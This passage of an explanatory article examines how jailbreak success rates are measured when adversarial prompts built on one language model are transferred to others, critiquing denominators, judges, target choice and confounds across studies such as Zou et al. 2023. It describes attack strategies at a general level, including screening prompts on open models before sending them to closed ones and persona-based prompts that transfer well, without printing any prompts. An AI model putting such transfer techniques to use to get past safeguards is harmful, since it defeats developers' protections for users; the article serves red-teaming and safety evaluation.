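# Measuring how often attacks made on one AI model succeed on others: transfer attack success rates, experimental designs and confounds

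## What a transfer attack is and what its success rate counts

A transfer attack on a language model is an adversarial prompt built against one model and then tried, unchanged, on another. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud, and an adversarial prompt is an input designed to get the answer anyway. A prompt that defeats one model may defeat many others or none. Researchers measure this with a percentage called the attack success rate (ASR). Two teams can report quite different rates from the same responses because they divide by different totals or have different rules for what counts as a success.

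### Safety training and the attacks on it

A model trained on huge amounts of internet text gains abilities that its developer may not want to offer to everyone. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual remedies as supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from sample answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where it learns from people's choices between answers. The part of this work meant to stop dangerous output is called safety training. Developers commonly add adversarial training, in which they make up attacks and then train the model to refuse them (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). Almost every leading model now goes through adversarial training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but attackers still succeed at a high rate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says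 developers have significantly increased the effort needed to get past safeguards.

A prompt that gets past these restrictions is a jailbreak. In a direct attack, the attacker builds the jailbreak on the model they want to defeat. In a transfer attack, they build it on a source model and send it to a target model. (NIST uses "direct prompting attack" differently, for any attack by the person typing to the system, even if the prompt came from another model.) *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) calls the source and target the "original" and "new" models, and *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) calls them the "development" and "evaluation" models.

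Transfer attacks are a security concern because a jailbreak found on an open model may also work on a closed one. Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers set by training, so anyone can run the model privately, inspect it and search for a working prompt for as long as they like. Others let people reach the model only through a website or a programming interface, but an attacker can still send it jailbreaks found on an open model. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built prompts on small open models, including Vicuna, that reached success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. They suspected that the GPT models were so vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Those models are long out of date, but such results are still hard to interpret,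 because a low rate like Claude's could mean that the model is safer or only that it is less like Vicuna.

Testers also care about transfer because they reuse old attacks, since writing new ones for every model is a lot of work. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, run known techniques from papers, practitioners and community submissions, and develop none of their own. OpenAI checks its model GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing. If nobody recorded which model such a prompt first worked on, the test has no identifiable source model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, mostly adapt published techniques instead of copying them, because they expect providers to have patched the exact wordings in circulation. If an old prompt fails word for word on a new model, such a patch may be the reason, and the failure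 then reveals little about how the model would handle a reworded version.

### One measurement, step by step

The tester begins with a list of base requests, the plain harmful requests that the attack tries to get answered. Maple and colleagues use 264, with 24 in each of eleven hazard categories. The tester, or whoever supplied the attack, then turns each base request into an adversarial prompt, using the source model to find out what works. Some attacks use the same fixed wrapper for every request, while others use a separate prompt for each.

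The tester then sends the same prompts, unchanged, to each target and collects the responses. The standing instructions at the start of the conversation, the length limit and the temperature (how much chance affects the choice of words) must also stay fixed. If the tester rewrote a prompt after seeing a target's response, that target would become a source, and the attack would be partly direct.

A judge marks each response as a success or a failure. The judge may be a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the judge compare the response with the base request, because an attack can change the wording so much that the adversarial prompt no longer shows what the attacker wanted. Finally, the tester divides the number of successes by a total.

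Take an invented case with ten base requests, one source and two targets, one prompt per request and one response per prompt.

| Model | Requests on which the attack succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8 of 10 |
| Target A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 | 6 of 10 |
| Target B | 1, 2 | 2 of 10 |

In this example, the source success rate (S-ASR) is 80%, and the transfer success rate (T-ASR) is 60% on target A and 20% on target B. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) uses both abbreviations and also reports the average T-ASR over all targets. Here that average would be 40%, which is 20 percentage points from the rate on each target.

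The prompt for request 9 failed on the source but worked on target A. T-ASR counts this as a success because it includes all ten requests. A conditional transfer rate excludes it because it includes only the eight prompts that worked on the source. Of those eight, five also worked on A (62.5%) and two on B (25%). *SEMA* (2026) calls this conditional rate "Transfer Attack Success Rate", so readers who see that term have to check the denominator. The two rates are close in this example, but they can differ widely. If only two prompts had worked on the source, and only those two had worked on A, the T-ASR on A would be 20% and the conditional rate 100%.

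Xu and colleagues add a transfer ratio, T-ASR divided by S-ASR, which is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. It exceeds 1 when an attack does better on the target than on the model it came from. It resembles a conditional rate but is not one, because request 9 still counts in A's favour. They also propose an index of how concentrated success is on a few models, calculated by dividing each model's rate by the sum of all the rates, squaring the results and adding them up. For the three models above, the shares are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, so the index is about 0.41, compared with 0.33 if success were perfectly even. The index does not measure the level of success, so an attack that works 2% of the time on every model gets the same value as one that works 90% of the time on every model. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues compared, 20 evaluated attacks by ASR alone.

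### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, that the name "attack success rate" is misleading. It suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but researchers usually report the share of goals met, where a goal is normally one base request. The two rates agree when each request has one prompt and one response. Suppose instead that the tester had written five prompts for each of the ten requests, and that on target B one of the five worked for six of the requests and none worked for the other four. Then 6 of 50 attacks succeeded (12%), and 6 of 10 goals were met (60%), if one success is enough to meet a goal. Both figures are accurate, but adding prompts can raise the number of goals met and never lower it, so a tester can increase the second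 figure without finding a better attack.

To sort this out, Chouldechova and colleagues borrow from medical statistics. If 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one, doctors want to know more than what happened to those particular patients. They want the survival rate in the wider population. The observed percentage is an estimate, and the population quantity behind it is the estimand. An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of a probability, and the researcher has to settle three matters before anyone can tell which probability it is. One is the success criterion, an exact definition of which responses count as undesirable for a given request (the judge only approximates it). Another is the distribution of requests, the population that the base requests are supposed to represent. The last is the conditions of attack: what the attacker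 knows, has and may do, including whether the source and the target are the same model. For a single try per request, the estimand is

α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)), P) = 1 ]

where P is a request drawn from the distribution, τ is the attack that turns it into an adversarial prompt, L is the target, and s is the success criterion, which equals 1 for a success. In a transfer attack, τ comes from some model other than L. A different rule for adding up several tries gives a different α.

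On this view, two rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands are quantities it makes sense to compare, given the conclusion someone wants to draw. It would not make sense, for example, to compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak researchers make similar comparisons. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, for instance, reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for a rival, but they picked the most promising of 392 responses per request for their own attack and gave the rival a single response. Differences between sets of requests can also make rates hard to compare. A higher success rate for "adult content" than for "crime" may only mean that the people who wrote the adult-content requests wrote easier ones.

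Some researchers also use "transfer" when they tune an attack on one set of requests and test it on new requests to the same model. If a study changes both the requests and the model, a drop in success can't be attributed to the change of model.

Comparing S-ASR with T-ASR, as nearly every transfer study does, also requires care. The attacker tuned the prompts on the source, perhaps on these same requests, and may have discarded the prompts that failed, but did neither on the target. A fresh run on the source might well give a lower success rate. In the invented case, some of the drop from 80% to 60% could therefore come from this tuning and selection rather than from any difference between the two models.

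The other requirement, measurement validity, means that each rate measures its estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Junjie Chu and colleagues had written as violations of AI providers' usage policies. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them with no attack, but some of the requests were harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. Harmless requests are a particular problem in a transfer study because the source and the target both answer them, and the tester records a transferred attack even though there was no refusal to overcome. A judge that makes more mistakes on one target's responses than on another's can also distort the comparison.

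### Strength, safety and relatedness

People draw at least three conclusions from a high T-ASR: that the attack is strong, that the target is unsafe, or that the source and target share a weakness. One rate can't support all three, and often it can't support any of them without further data.

If someone also sent the same ten requests to both targets without an attack, target A might answer requests 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, and target B might answer none. The attack may then have contributed nothing to five of its six successes on A. It did three times as well on A as on B by T-ASR, but it did better on B by the number of answers it added, which was two on B and one on A. Ten requests are far too few to settle anything, but the example shows why a transfer study needs a separate measurement of the target's safety level, meaning how well it resists harmful requests. Plain requests measure only one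 form of this resistance. Maple and colleagues treat safety under plain requests and robustness under attack as related but distinct properties, and a model can do well on one and poorly on the other.

Differences between targets are clearest when the attacks have no source model. Timm and colleagues had experts put together 500 jailbreaks without tuning them to any model, and ran them on four leading models in July 2026. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas of misuse. Of the 500, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5, 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All four models received the same prompts, and there was no source model that could be more similar to one target than to another, so the differences most likely come from the targets' own defences.

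Strength and relatedness need their own measurements. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) define a jailbreak's strength as the average score, from 0 to 1, that a judge gives ten of the source model's responses. A prompt that works every time therefore scores higher than one that barely succeeds once, although S-ASR might record both as a single success. To measure relatedness, they use only harmless prompts. For each prompt, they find the other prompts with the most similar internal representations in each model, then measure how much the two models' lists overlap. Since none of these prompts should trigger a refusal, the result doesn't depend on how readily either model refuses.

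There may be other explanations besides these three. NIST, summarising research on older machine-learning systems, names the target's own vulnerability and the source model's complexity as the two main factors in transfer. The source model's complexity is a property of neither the attack nor the target. To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to vary one factor and keep the others constant, which is hard with models that other people have trained. If the experiment uses one source and several targets, the prompts stay the same, but the targets differ in both their safety and how closely they are related to the source.

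## Experiments with one source model and several targets

The simplest way to study transfer is to build attack prompts on one model, or on a few similar ones, and send them to several others. Summarising the results is harder, because an average over the targets depends heavily on which targets the researchers picked, and separate success rates for the source and a target don't show how often the same attack worked on both.

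### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues made three prompts, each a piece of text that can go with any request. Two came from separate searches on two sizes of Vicuna. The third came from a search on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. Each search used 25 requests. They then tried the prompts on 388 other requests, and on the closed targets they got these success rates, in per cent of requests:

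| What counts as a success | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no attack | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The better of the two Vicuna prompts | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco prompt | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four prompts | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row counts an attack as successful if any of four prompts works, the fourth being the other three joined together. The headline rates of 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude come from this row. No single prompt did better than 36.1% on PaLM-2. Zou and colleagues give a figure of 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their introduction, but this matches neither the table nor the text of their results, which gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

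For the second row, by contrast, Zou and colleagues ran both Vicuna prompts on each target and kept the higher rate. The better prompt may differ between targets, and an attacker couldn't know in advance which one it would be. For open targets, they kept the highest of three rates according to their text, but an average according to a figure caption.

Zou and colleagues used an even looser rule for PaLM-2. They ran the GPT and Claude models at temperature zero to make the responses repeatable, but for PaLM-2 they checked eight responses to each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. Under this rule, a success rate of 36.1% means that between 4.5% and 36.1% of all responses were harmful, with the low end applying if each successful request had only one harmful response. PaLM-2's higher success rate than GPT-4's (36.1% against 29.1%) is therefore not evidence that PaLM-2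 was easier to attack.

The attack's success rate seems to have fallen much less on new requests than on new models. When Zou and colleagues built a prompt on Vicuna alone, it worked on all 25 of the requests they had used and on 98% of 100 others. When they used Llama-2, an open model from Meta, instead, the figures were 88% and 84%. But the other requests may not have been very different from the first 25. *HarmBench* (2024), a later benchmark, counted only 58 distinct behaviours among the roughly 500 entries in the collection that Zou and colleagues drew on.

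Later tests of the same attack gave much lower rates on GPT-4. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), prompts built on Vicuna worked 4% of the time on GPT-4. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a fuller set of the benchmark's results, including 80% on Vicuna and 47% on GPT-3.5. The best result on GPT-4 in *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (2024), with Guanaco and Vicuna as joint sources, was 2.39%. The counting rule can't fully explain the lower rates, because even the single prompts in the 2023 experiment worked about 30% of the time on GPT-4. The requests, the judge and possibly the version of GPT-4 also changed, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

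### Two sources and seven targets

In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared their new attack with a baseline, a lightly adjusted version of the 2023 attack. For each attack, they built a prompt on 20 requests from HarmBench and tested it on 200. The source was Llama-3-8B in one set of trials and Llama-2-7B in the other. The targets were whichever Llama model wasn't the source, four other small open models (Gemma, Qwen2, Yi-1.5 and Vicuna) and two closed models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). They ran each experiment three times and averaged the results.

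A single classifier judged every response. It agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time when the *HarmBench* team tested it, but that is an overall rate, and the classifier could make more mistakes on some targets than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues say jailbreak researchers rarely check for this.

The 20 requests appear to be among the 200, which would inflate the results slightly. If the new attack's prompt worked on all 20 on Llama-3, the S-ASR of 85.2% would fall to 83.6% on the remaining 180. At least 180 of the 200 requests were therefore new for both the source and the targets. This means T-ASR involves both a new request and a new model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two, calling transfer to new requests "intra-model" and transfer to new models "inter-model". S-ASR already involves new requests,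 so the gap between the two rates comes mainly from the change of model and the source's advantage from tuning.

With Llama-3 as the source, mean T-ASR was 18.4% for the baseline and 50.3% for the new attack. S-ASR was 31.5% and 85.2%.

### Which targets are in the average

None of the seven targets had a T-ASR very close to the average of 50.3%. Yang and colleagues describe four of them (Qwen2, Yi, Vicuna and GPT-3.5) as having weaker defences, and on these four the mean rose from 30.0% with the baseline to 76.7% with the new attack. On Llama-2, Gemma and GPT-4, it rose from 2.8% to 15.1%. With the same prompts, a team would have reported a transfer rate of 77% if it had tested only the first four models, or 15% if it had tested only the other three. With one target like the first group and six like the second, the average would have been about 24%.

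It's also unclear whether the new attack raised the success rate more on the weaker targets or the stronger ones. The increase was larger on the weaker targets in percentage points (47 versus 12), but proportionally larger on the stronger ones (more than fivefold versus 2.6-fold).

Averages can also be misleading when comparing sources. The new attack had a mean T-ASR of 50.3% with Llama-3 as the source and 49.9% with Llama-2, but the two target lists differ. Llama-3's list includes Llama-2, where the attack worked 21.0% of the time, and Llama-2's list includes Llama-3, where it worked 5.2% of the time. On the six targets that both lists share, the mean is higher for prompts from Llama-2 (57.3%) than for prompts from Llama-3 (55.2%). With only three runs, neither difference means much, but a ranking of sources should at least use the same targets for each.

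The labels "weaker" and "stronger" have a further problem. Yang and colleagues report no results for plain requests, although HarmBench includes such a test. The main evidence in their experiment that Qwen2 has weaker defences than GPT-4 is that attacks work on it more often, so their finding that T-ASR often comes close to S-ASR on weaker targets is nearly circular.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, did test plain requests, and gave them as many tries as the attacks. They used 100 requests with 15 tries each, and counted a request as a success if any try worked. For the 2023 attack they had five prompts, some from its original authors and some that they built themselves on Vicuna and Llama-2. These are the rates on the four models that were only targets:

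| Target | Plain requests | 2023 attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 2% |

Results again differ between weak and strong targets, but some of the difference has nothing to do with transfer. GPT-3.5 answers more than half of these requests if each is asked 15 times without an attack. On Claude Sonnet 4, the attack did slightly worse than no attack.

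The order of the targets can also change with the attack. Another saved prompt in the same study worked on 44% of requests on Claude Sonnet 4, 9% on GPT-4o and 2% on Llama-2, so Claude was the easiest of the three for this prompt, after being the hardest for the 2023 attack. A target that is weak or strong against one attack may not be so against the next.

Luo and Han mostly left out the leading closed models, partly because attacks almost never succeeded on them in pilot runs. An average that included several of those models would be much lower.

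### Dividing the target rate by the source rate

If an attack does better on the targets, it may transfer better, or it may just be stronger on every model. The transfer ratio, T-ASR divided by S-ASR, is a rough way to tell. With Llama-3 as the source, the ratio was 0.58 for the baseline and 0.59 for the new attack. Success on the targets grew roughly in proportion to success on the source, which suggests that the new attack is stronger but transfers about as well as the baseline. With Llama-2 as the source, the ratio rose from 0.40 to 0.64. S-ASR grew by about half while mean T-ASR more than doubled, so greater strength on the source doesn't seem to fully explain the gain on the targets.

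This reading is probably too simple. The new attack differs from the baseline in two ways, and Yang and colleagues also tested versions with only one of the two changes. One of these intermediate versions did far better than the other, and it is the one in this table (rates in per cent):

| Source | Attack | S-ASR | Four weaker targets | Three stronger targets | All seven | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
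| Llama-3 | Baseline | 31.5 | 30.0 | 2.8 | 18.4 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3 | Intermediate | 51.0 | 73.3 | 6.6 | 44.8 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3 | New | 85.2 | 76.7 | 15.1 | 50.3 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2 | Baseline | 50.8 | 33.4 | 3.4 | 20.5 | 0.40 |
| Llama-2 | Intermediate | 81.7 | 77.5 | 10.8 | 49.3 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2 | New | 77.8 | 77.8 | 12.6 | 49.9 | 0.64 |

With Llama-3 as the source, the intermediate version has a ratio of 0.88, far above that of the baseline or the full attack. The step to the full attack lowered the ratio because it added 34 points on the source but only 3 on the weaker targets and 8 on the stronger ones. Most of the gains on the weaker targets had come earlier. The baseline and the full attack have nearly the same overall ratio, but this looks like a coincidence, because the ratio moved in opposite directions for the two groups of targets. It fell from 0.95 to 0.90 for the weaker ones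 and doubled from 0.09 to 0.18 for the stronger ones.

The problem arises partly because no success rate can exceed 100%, which limits the ratio to 3.2 when S-ASR is 31.5% and to about 1.2 when S-ASR is 85.2%. On GPT-3.5, the ratio fell from 1.49 to 0.85 even though the attack's success rate there rose from 46.8% to 72.2%. An attack that rarely works can also have a high ratio. The other intermediate version, built on Llama-2, scored 0.90 with success rates of only 20.7% on the source and 18.6% on the targets. The 0.58 is also uncertain because the three baseline runs on Llama-3 differed enormously from one another.

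Still, there is independent evidence that higher success on the source model doesn't always mean better transfer. Zou and colleagues measured success on closed models during one of their 500-step searches. It rose during the first half and then began to fall, while the prompt's fit to its source models kept improving slightly. They took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the prompt had come to depend on quirks of the source models that other models don't share. So a researcher who picks the prompt that does best on the source may get one that transfers less well than an earlier version.

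### How often the same attack works on both models

Call one prompt combined with one base request an attempt. If S is the share of all attempts that succeed on the source, and B is the share that succeed on both models, the conditional transfer rate is

C = B / S

Researchers often publish S and the corresponding share for the target, T, but not B. Take the new attack with Llama-3 as the source and Llama-2 as the target, where S-ASR was 85.2% and T-ASR 21.0%. Three runs of 200 requests make 600 attempts, of which about 511 succeeded on Llama-3 and 126 on Llama-2. At one extreme, all 126 were among the 511, and the conditional rate is 25%. At the other, as many as possible of the 126 were among the 89 attempts that failed on Llama-3. That leaves 37 that worked on both, and a conditional rate of 7%. The published totals fit anything in between. In general,

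max(0, S + T − 1) / S ≤ C ≤ min(1, T / S)

The conditional rate can be no higher than the transfer ratio, or 1 if the ratio is above 1. People who read the ratio as a conditional rate are assuming, probably without noticing, that the two models' successes overlap as much as possible.

If success on Llama-3 were unrelated to success on Llama-2, the conditional rate would equal the overall T-ASR of 21%. Since 21% lies within the range from 7% to 25%, it is impossible to tell from the totals whether an attempt that works on Llama-3 is more likely than others to work on Llama-2. The range is narrower when both rates are high. For Vicuna, with a T-ASR of 88.2%, it runs from 86% to 100%. For the baseline attack on GPT-3.5, it runs from 0% to 100%, so the totals provide no information about the overlap. Calculating the conditional rate requires the results for each request on each model, which researchers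 have but usually don't publish.

Whether to use the conditional rate or T-ASR depends on the question. *SEMA* argues for the conditional rate because an attacker could use a small or open model as a filter, discard the prompts that fail on it, and send only the rest to a large closed model. T-ASR is the right measure of how often an unfiltered batch of transferred prompts succeeds on a target.

Conditional rates from different source models are also hard to compare, because each source selects a different set of attacks. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that try to divert an AI agent from its task while it uses the web. Of the injections that worked on GPT-5, 82.5% on average also worked on another model, compared with 39.1% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 was the hardest model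 to divert, so the attacks that worked on it had either beaten the strongest defences or were on tasks where any model is easy to divert. They might well have worked on other models more often than DeepSeek-R1's set even if GPT-5 had nothing special in common with those models.

### Other sets of requests

Yang and colleagues took the prompts they had built on Llama-3 and tried them, without further tuning, on two more sets of requests. One was a sample of 320 from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark that covers risks named in government regulations and company policies. The other was WildAttack, 217 harmful questions. The new attack's success rates, in per cent, were:

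| Requests | Llama-3 (source) | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Mean of seven targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 85.2 | 21.0 | 72.2 | 13.5 | 50.3 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 74.4 | 56.2 | 85.2 | 59.4 | 72.4 |
| WildAttack | 75.1 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 46.1 |

GPT-4 looks well defended on two of these sets and poorly defended on the third, AIR-Bench, probably because models answer many AIR-Bench requests even without an attack. In *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), which used no attack, even the comparatively strong Claude 3 models refused only about 71% of requests in the categories that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk or unacceptable. Without a test of the same 320 questions as plain requests, we can't tell how much the attack contributed to GPT-4's 59.4% rate. Easier requests can't fully explain the difference, because the source model's own rate was 11 points lower on AIR-Bench than on HarmBench.

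GPT-3.5 shows the opposite pattern, with the success rate falling from 72.2% on HarmBench to 10.9% on WildAttack. This may be partly because of how the WildAttack questions were chosen. For an earlier paper, *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (2023), some of the same researchers prepared a 217-question version and removed questions that ChatGPT answered unsafely when asked directly. Yang and colleagues probably used a public set of the same size and name, which others have reused, for example in *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026). If so, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, faced only questions that a version of it was known to refuse. The questions were not filtered in this way for Vicuna and Qwen2, and the attack succeeded on about 95% of them on both models.

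But the filter probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because ChatGPT could still be jailbroken on these questions. In the earlier paper, a collection of mostly hand-written jailbreaks worked on it 46% of the time, though that figure is on the high side because the researchers had kept only jailbreaks with high success rates.

The transfer ratio also varies with the set of requests. It was near 0.6 on HarmBench and near 1 on AIR-Bench for both the baseline and the new attack, but on WildAttack it was 0.28 for the baseline and 0.61 for the new attack. The apparent finding that the new attack transfers no better from Llama-3 than the baseline therefore depends on which requests the testers chose.

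Yang and colleagues' printed averages for AIR-Bench and WildAttack include the source model, Llama-3, but their HarmBench average doesn't, so the first two have to be recalculated without it before they can be compared with the third. For the new attack, removing Llama-3 lowers the AIR-Bench average from 72.6% to 72.4% and the WildAttack average from 49.8% to 46.1%. The baseline's WildAttack average falls from 10.8% to 8.1%. The baseline's printed AIR-Bench average is 32.3%, but the individual rates average 38.3% with or without Llama-3, so the printed figure is probably a typing error.

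In Luo and Han's study, including the source models in the average changes which attack looks better. Across all six models, the 2023 attack has an average success rate of 49.7%, and another attack, DSN, averages 54.8%. Both sets of prompts came at least partly from Vicuna and Llama-2, two of the six models. On the other four, the 2023 attack averages 39.0% and DSN 34.8%. Luo and Han chose DSN as one of the attacks for their later tests because of its strong overall performance, but much of its lead came from a 97% success rate on Llama-2, one of its source models.

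## Studies that compare many pairs of models

When prompts from a single source fail on a target, the target may be well defended, or the prompts may just suit other models better. A study with several sources and several targets can help to tell these apart. Its results fit in a transfer matrix, a table with source models as rows, target models as columns and success rates in the cells. In this invented example, the rates are in per cent:

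| Source | Target X | Target Y | Target Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Q | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| R | 40 | 20 | 50 |

Prompts from all three sources succeed 20 points more often on X than on Y, so X probably has weaker defences. P's prompts beat Q's by 10 points on every target, so P is probably the better model to build attacks on. R's prompts do worse than Q's on X and Y but 40 points better than Q's on Z, which suggests that R and Z share a weakness that the other models don't have. A team that tested only Z would therefore have called R the strongest source, and Z would have seemed the weakest target to anyone who used only R's prompts.

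Researchers can fill a matrix of transfer success rates by building new prompts on every source model, running one fixed set of prompts on every model, or replaying attacks from public competitions. The method they choose affects what they can conclude.

### Prompts built on each source

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, ran the search method of Zou and colleagues on 21 sources, each a single model or a small group of models, and made three new prompts per source. Their main targets were 13 open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

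Zou and colleagues had looked for stock refusal phrases, but Meade and colleagues judged responses with a classifier called Llama-Guard. They reported the attack success rate minus the rate of harmful answers to plain requests, and set negative results to zero. This avoids crediting an attack for requests that the target answers anyway, but it also means that the maximum score differs between targets. Koala-7B gave harmful answers to 32% of the plain requests, so no attack could gain more than 68 points on it, compared with 100 on Llama-2. The main tests reused the 25 requests from building the attack prompts, so only the model changed between source and target.

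Prompts from the source models that Zou and colleagues used worked to some extent on two targets, MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one of the Starling models, the mean gain was zero. The test used only 25 requests, so it could have missed a small effect. A prompt that works on 11% of requests in general would fail on all 25 about one time in 20. Prompts didn't reliably transfer even between two sizes of Llama-2.

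The three most resistant families, Llama-2, Gemma and Starling, had all gone through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. Most of the vulnerable models had learnt to refuse only by fine-tuning on sample answers. Transferred prompts also often failed on OpenChat-3.5, even though it had no preference optimisation for safety.

To compare the two kinds of training more closely, Meade and colleagues took the raw Llama-2-7B, before Meta's chat training, and fine-tuned separate copies on different sets of sample answers, including one set written by Meta's own chat version. The copy trained on that set gave harmful answers to 0.2% of plain requests, averaged over five collections, and the chat version gave none. But when the team ran the search directly on each model, it broke the copy within the first few steps, while the chat version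 was much harder to break. Since both started from the same raw model, the difference must come from the later training. The cause could still be the amount of safety training rather than the kind, because the copies had only one to three passes through their data.

The matrix shows much less about transfer from well-defended models. On Llama-2-13B, two of the three prompts failed on all 25 requests after a day of searching, and the mean gain of 4 points implies that the other prompt worked on three requests. These prompts barely worked on the model they came from, so their failure on other models is weak evidence about transfer.

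Later attacks succeeded more often. Yang and colleagues reached 78% on Llama-2-7B with prompts built on that model and 21% with prompts built on Llama-3, although they used different requests and a different judge. The near-zero results therefore seem to reflect one search method with a limited budget rather than a fixed property of preference-optimised models. Meade and colleagues also reproduced part of the 2023 results when they used the original requests and the refusal-phrase rule, so the two teams disagree less in their measurements than in their conclusions. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, the journal version, claims that such prompts are "not consistently transferable", which is milder than the original "not universal".

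### One set of prompts for every model

In the final version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), Angell, Brinkmann and He ran the same prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies and 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark into 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from each model, or about two million in all. Any of the 20 models can be the source and any of the other 19 the target, which makes 380 ordered pairs.

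The judge was another language model, GPT-4o-mini. It compared each response with the base request and gave a score from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful the response was. From the ten scores, Angell and colleagues calculated two quantities for each prompt and model:

strength: μ(x, M) = (1/10) × Σ J(p, r_j)

maximum score: δ(x, M) = max J(p, r_j)

Here x is the adversarial prompt, p the base request, r_1 to r_10 the responses of model M, and J the judge's score. They used strength for the source, but for the target they counted a success if the highest of the ten scores was at least 0.5. A prompt that scores 1 once and 0 nine times therefore has a strength of only 0.1 on a source but counts as a success on a target.

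For nearly one prompt in five, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by a full point, so a single response would often have been misleading. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) said that even ten responses are "nowhere near enough" to catch rare harmful answers.

### Predicting which prompts will work

To test whether strength on the source predicts success on the target, Angell and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick at random one prompt that succeeded on the target and one that failed. The AUROC is the probability that the successful prompt was the stronger of the two on the source, with ties counting as half:

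AUROC = Pr[ μ(x⁺) > μ(x⁻) ] + ½ Pr[ μ(x⁺) = μ(x⁻) ]

where x⁺ is the prompt that succeeded, x⁻ is the prompt that failed, and μ is the strength on the source. A value of 1 means that every successful prompt was stronger on the source than every failed one, and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

AUROC measures how well the source ranks the prompts, while T-ASR measures how many of them work on the target. The two can be very different, as these invented cases with 100 prompts show:

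| Prompts that succeed on the target | T-ASR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The two that are strongest on the source | 2% | 1.00 |
| The strongest and the 50th strongest | 2% | 0.76 |
| 90 prompts, unrelated to strength on the source | 90% | 0.50 |

The first target resists almost every prompt, but an attacker who tried the strongest prompts first would succeed immediately. The third target is very unsafe, and testing prompts on the source beforehand would not help. AUROC is unstable when few prompts succeed. In the second case, the position of a single prompt lowers it from 1.00 to 0.76.

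AUROC also depends on how many prompts in the set have no chance of working on either model. Suppose that 100 prompts all have some strength on the source, that 20 of them succeed on the target, and that success there is unrelated to strength on the source. The AUROC is 0.5. If we add 100 prompts that are too garbled to work on either model and have zero strength on the source, T-ASR falls from 20% to 10%. The AUROC rises to 0.78, even though strength on the source still doesn't predict which of the original prompts will succeed on the target.

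This may matter for the study, because some of its 33 strategies disguise the request with a cipher or remove its vowels. Angell described a model that couldn't read a request without vowels and gave a useless answer. He also said that success rates were low overall. In the final version, Angell and colleagues report that persona-based prompts transfer far more often than cipher-based ones. They suggest that attacks in ordinary language exploit representations that models share, whereas ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. But a cipher can also fail because the target can't decode it, which is quite likely for the smallest models and has little to do with safety or shared weaknesses.

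### Similar models

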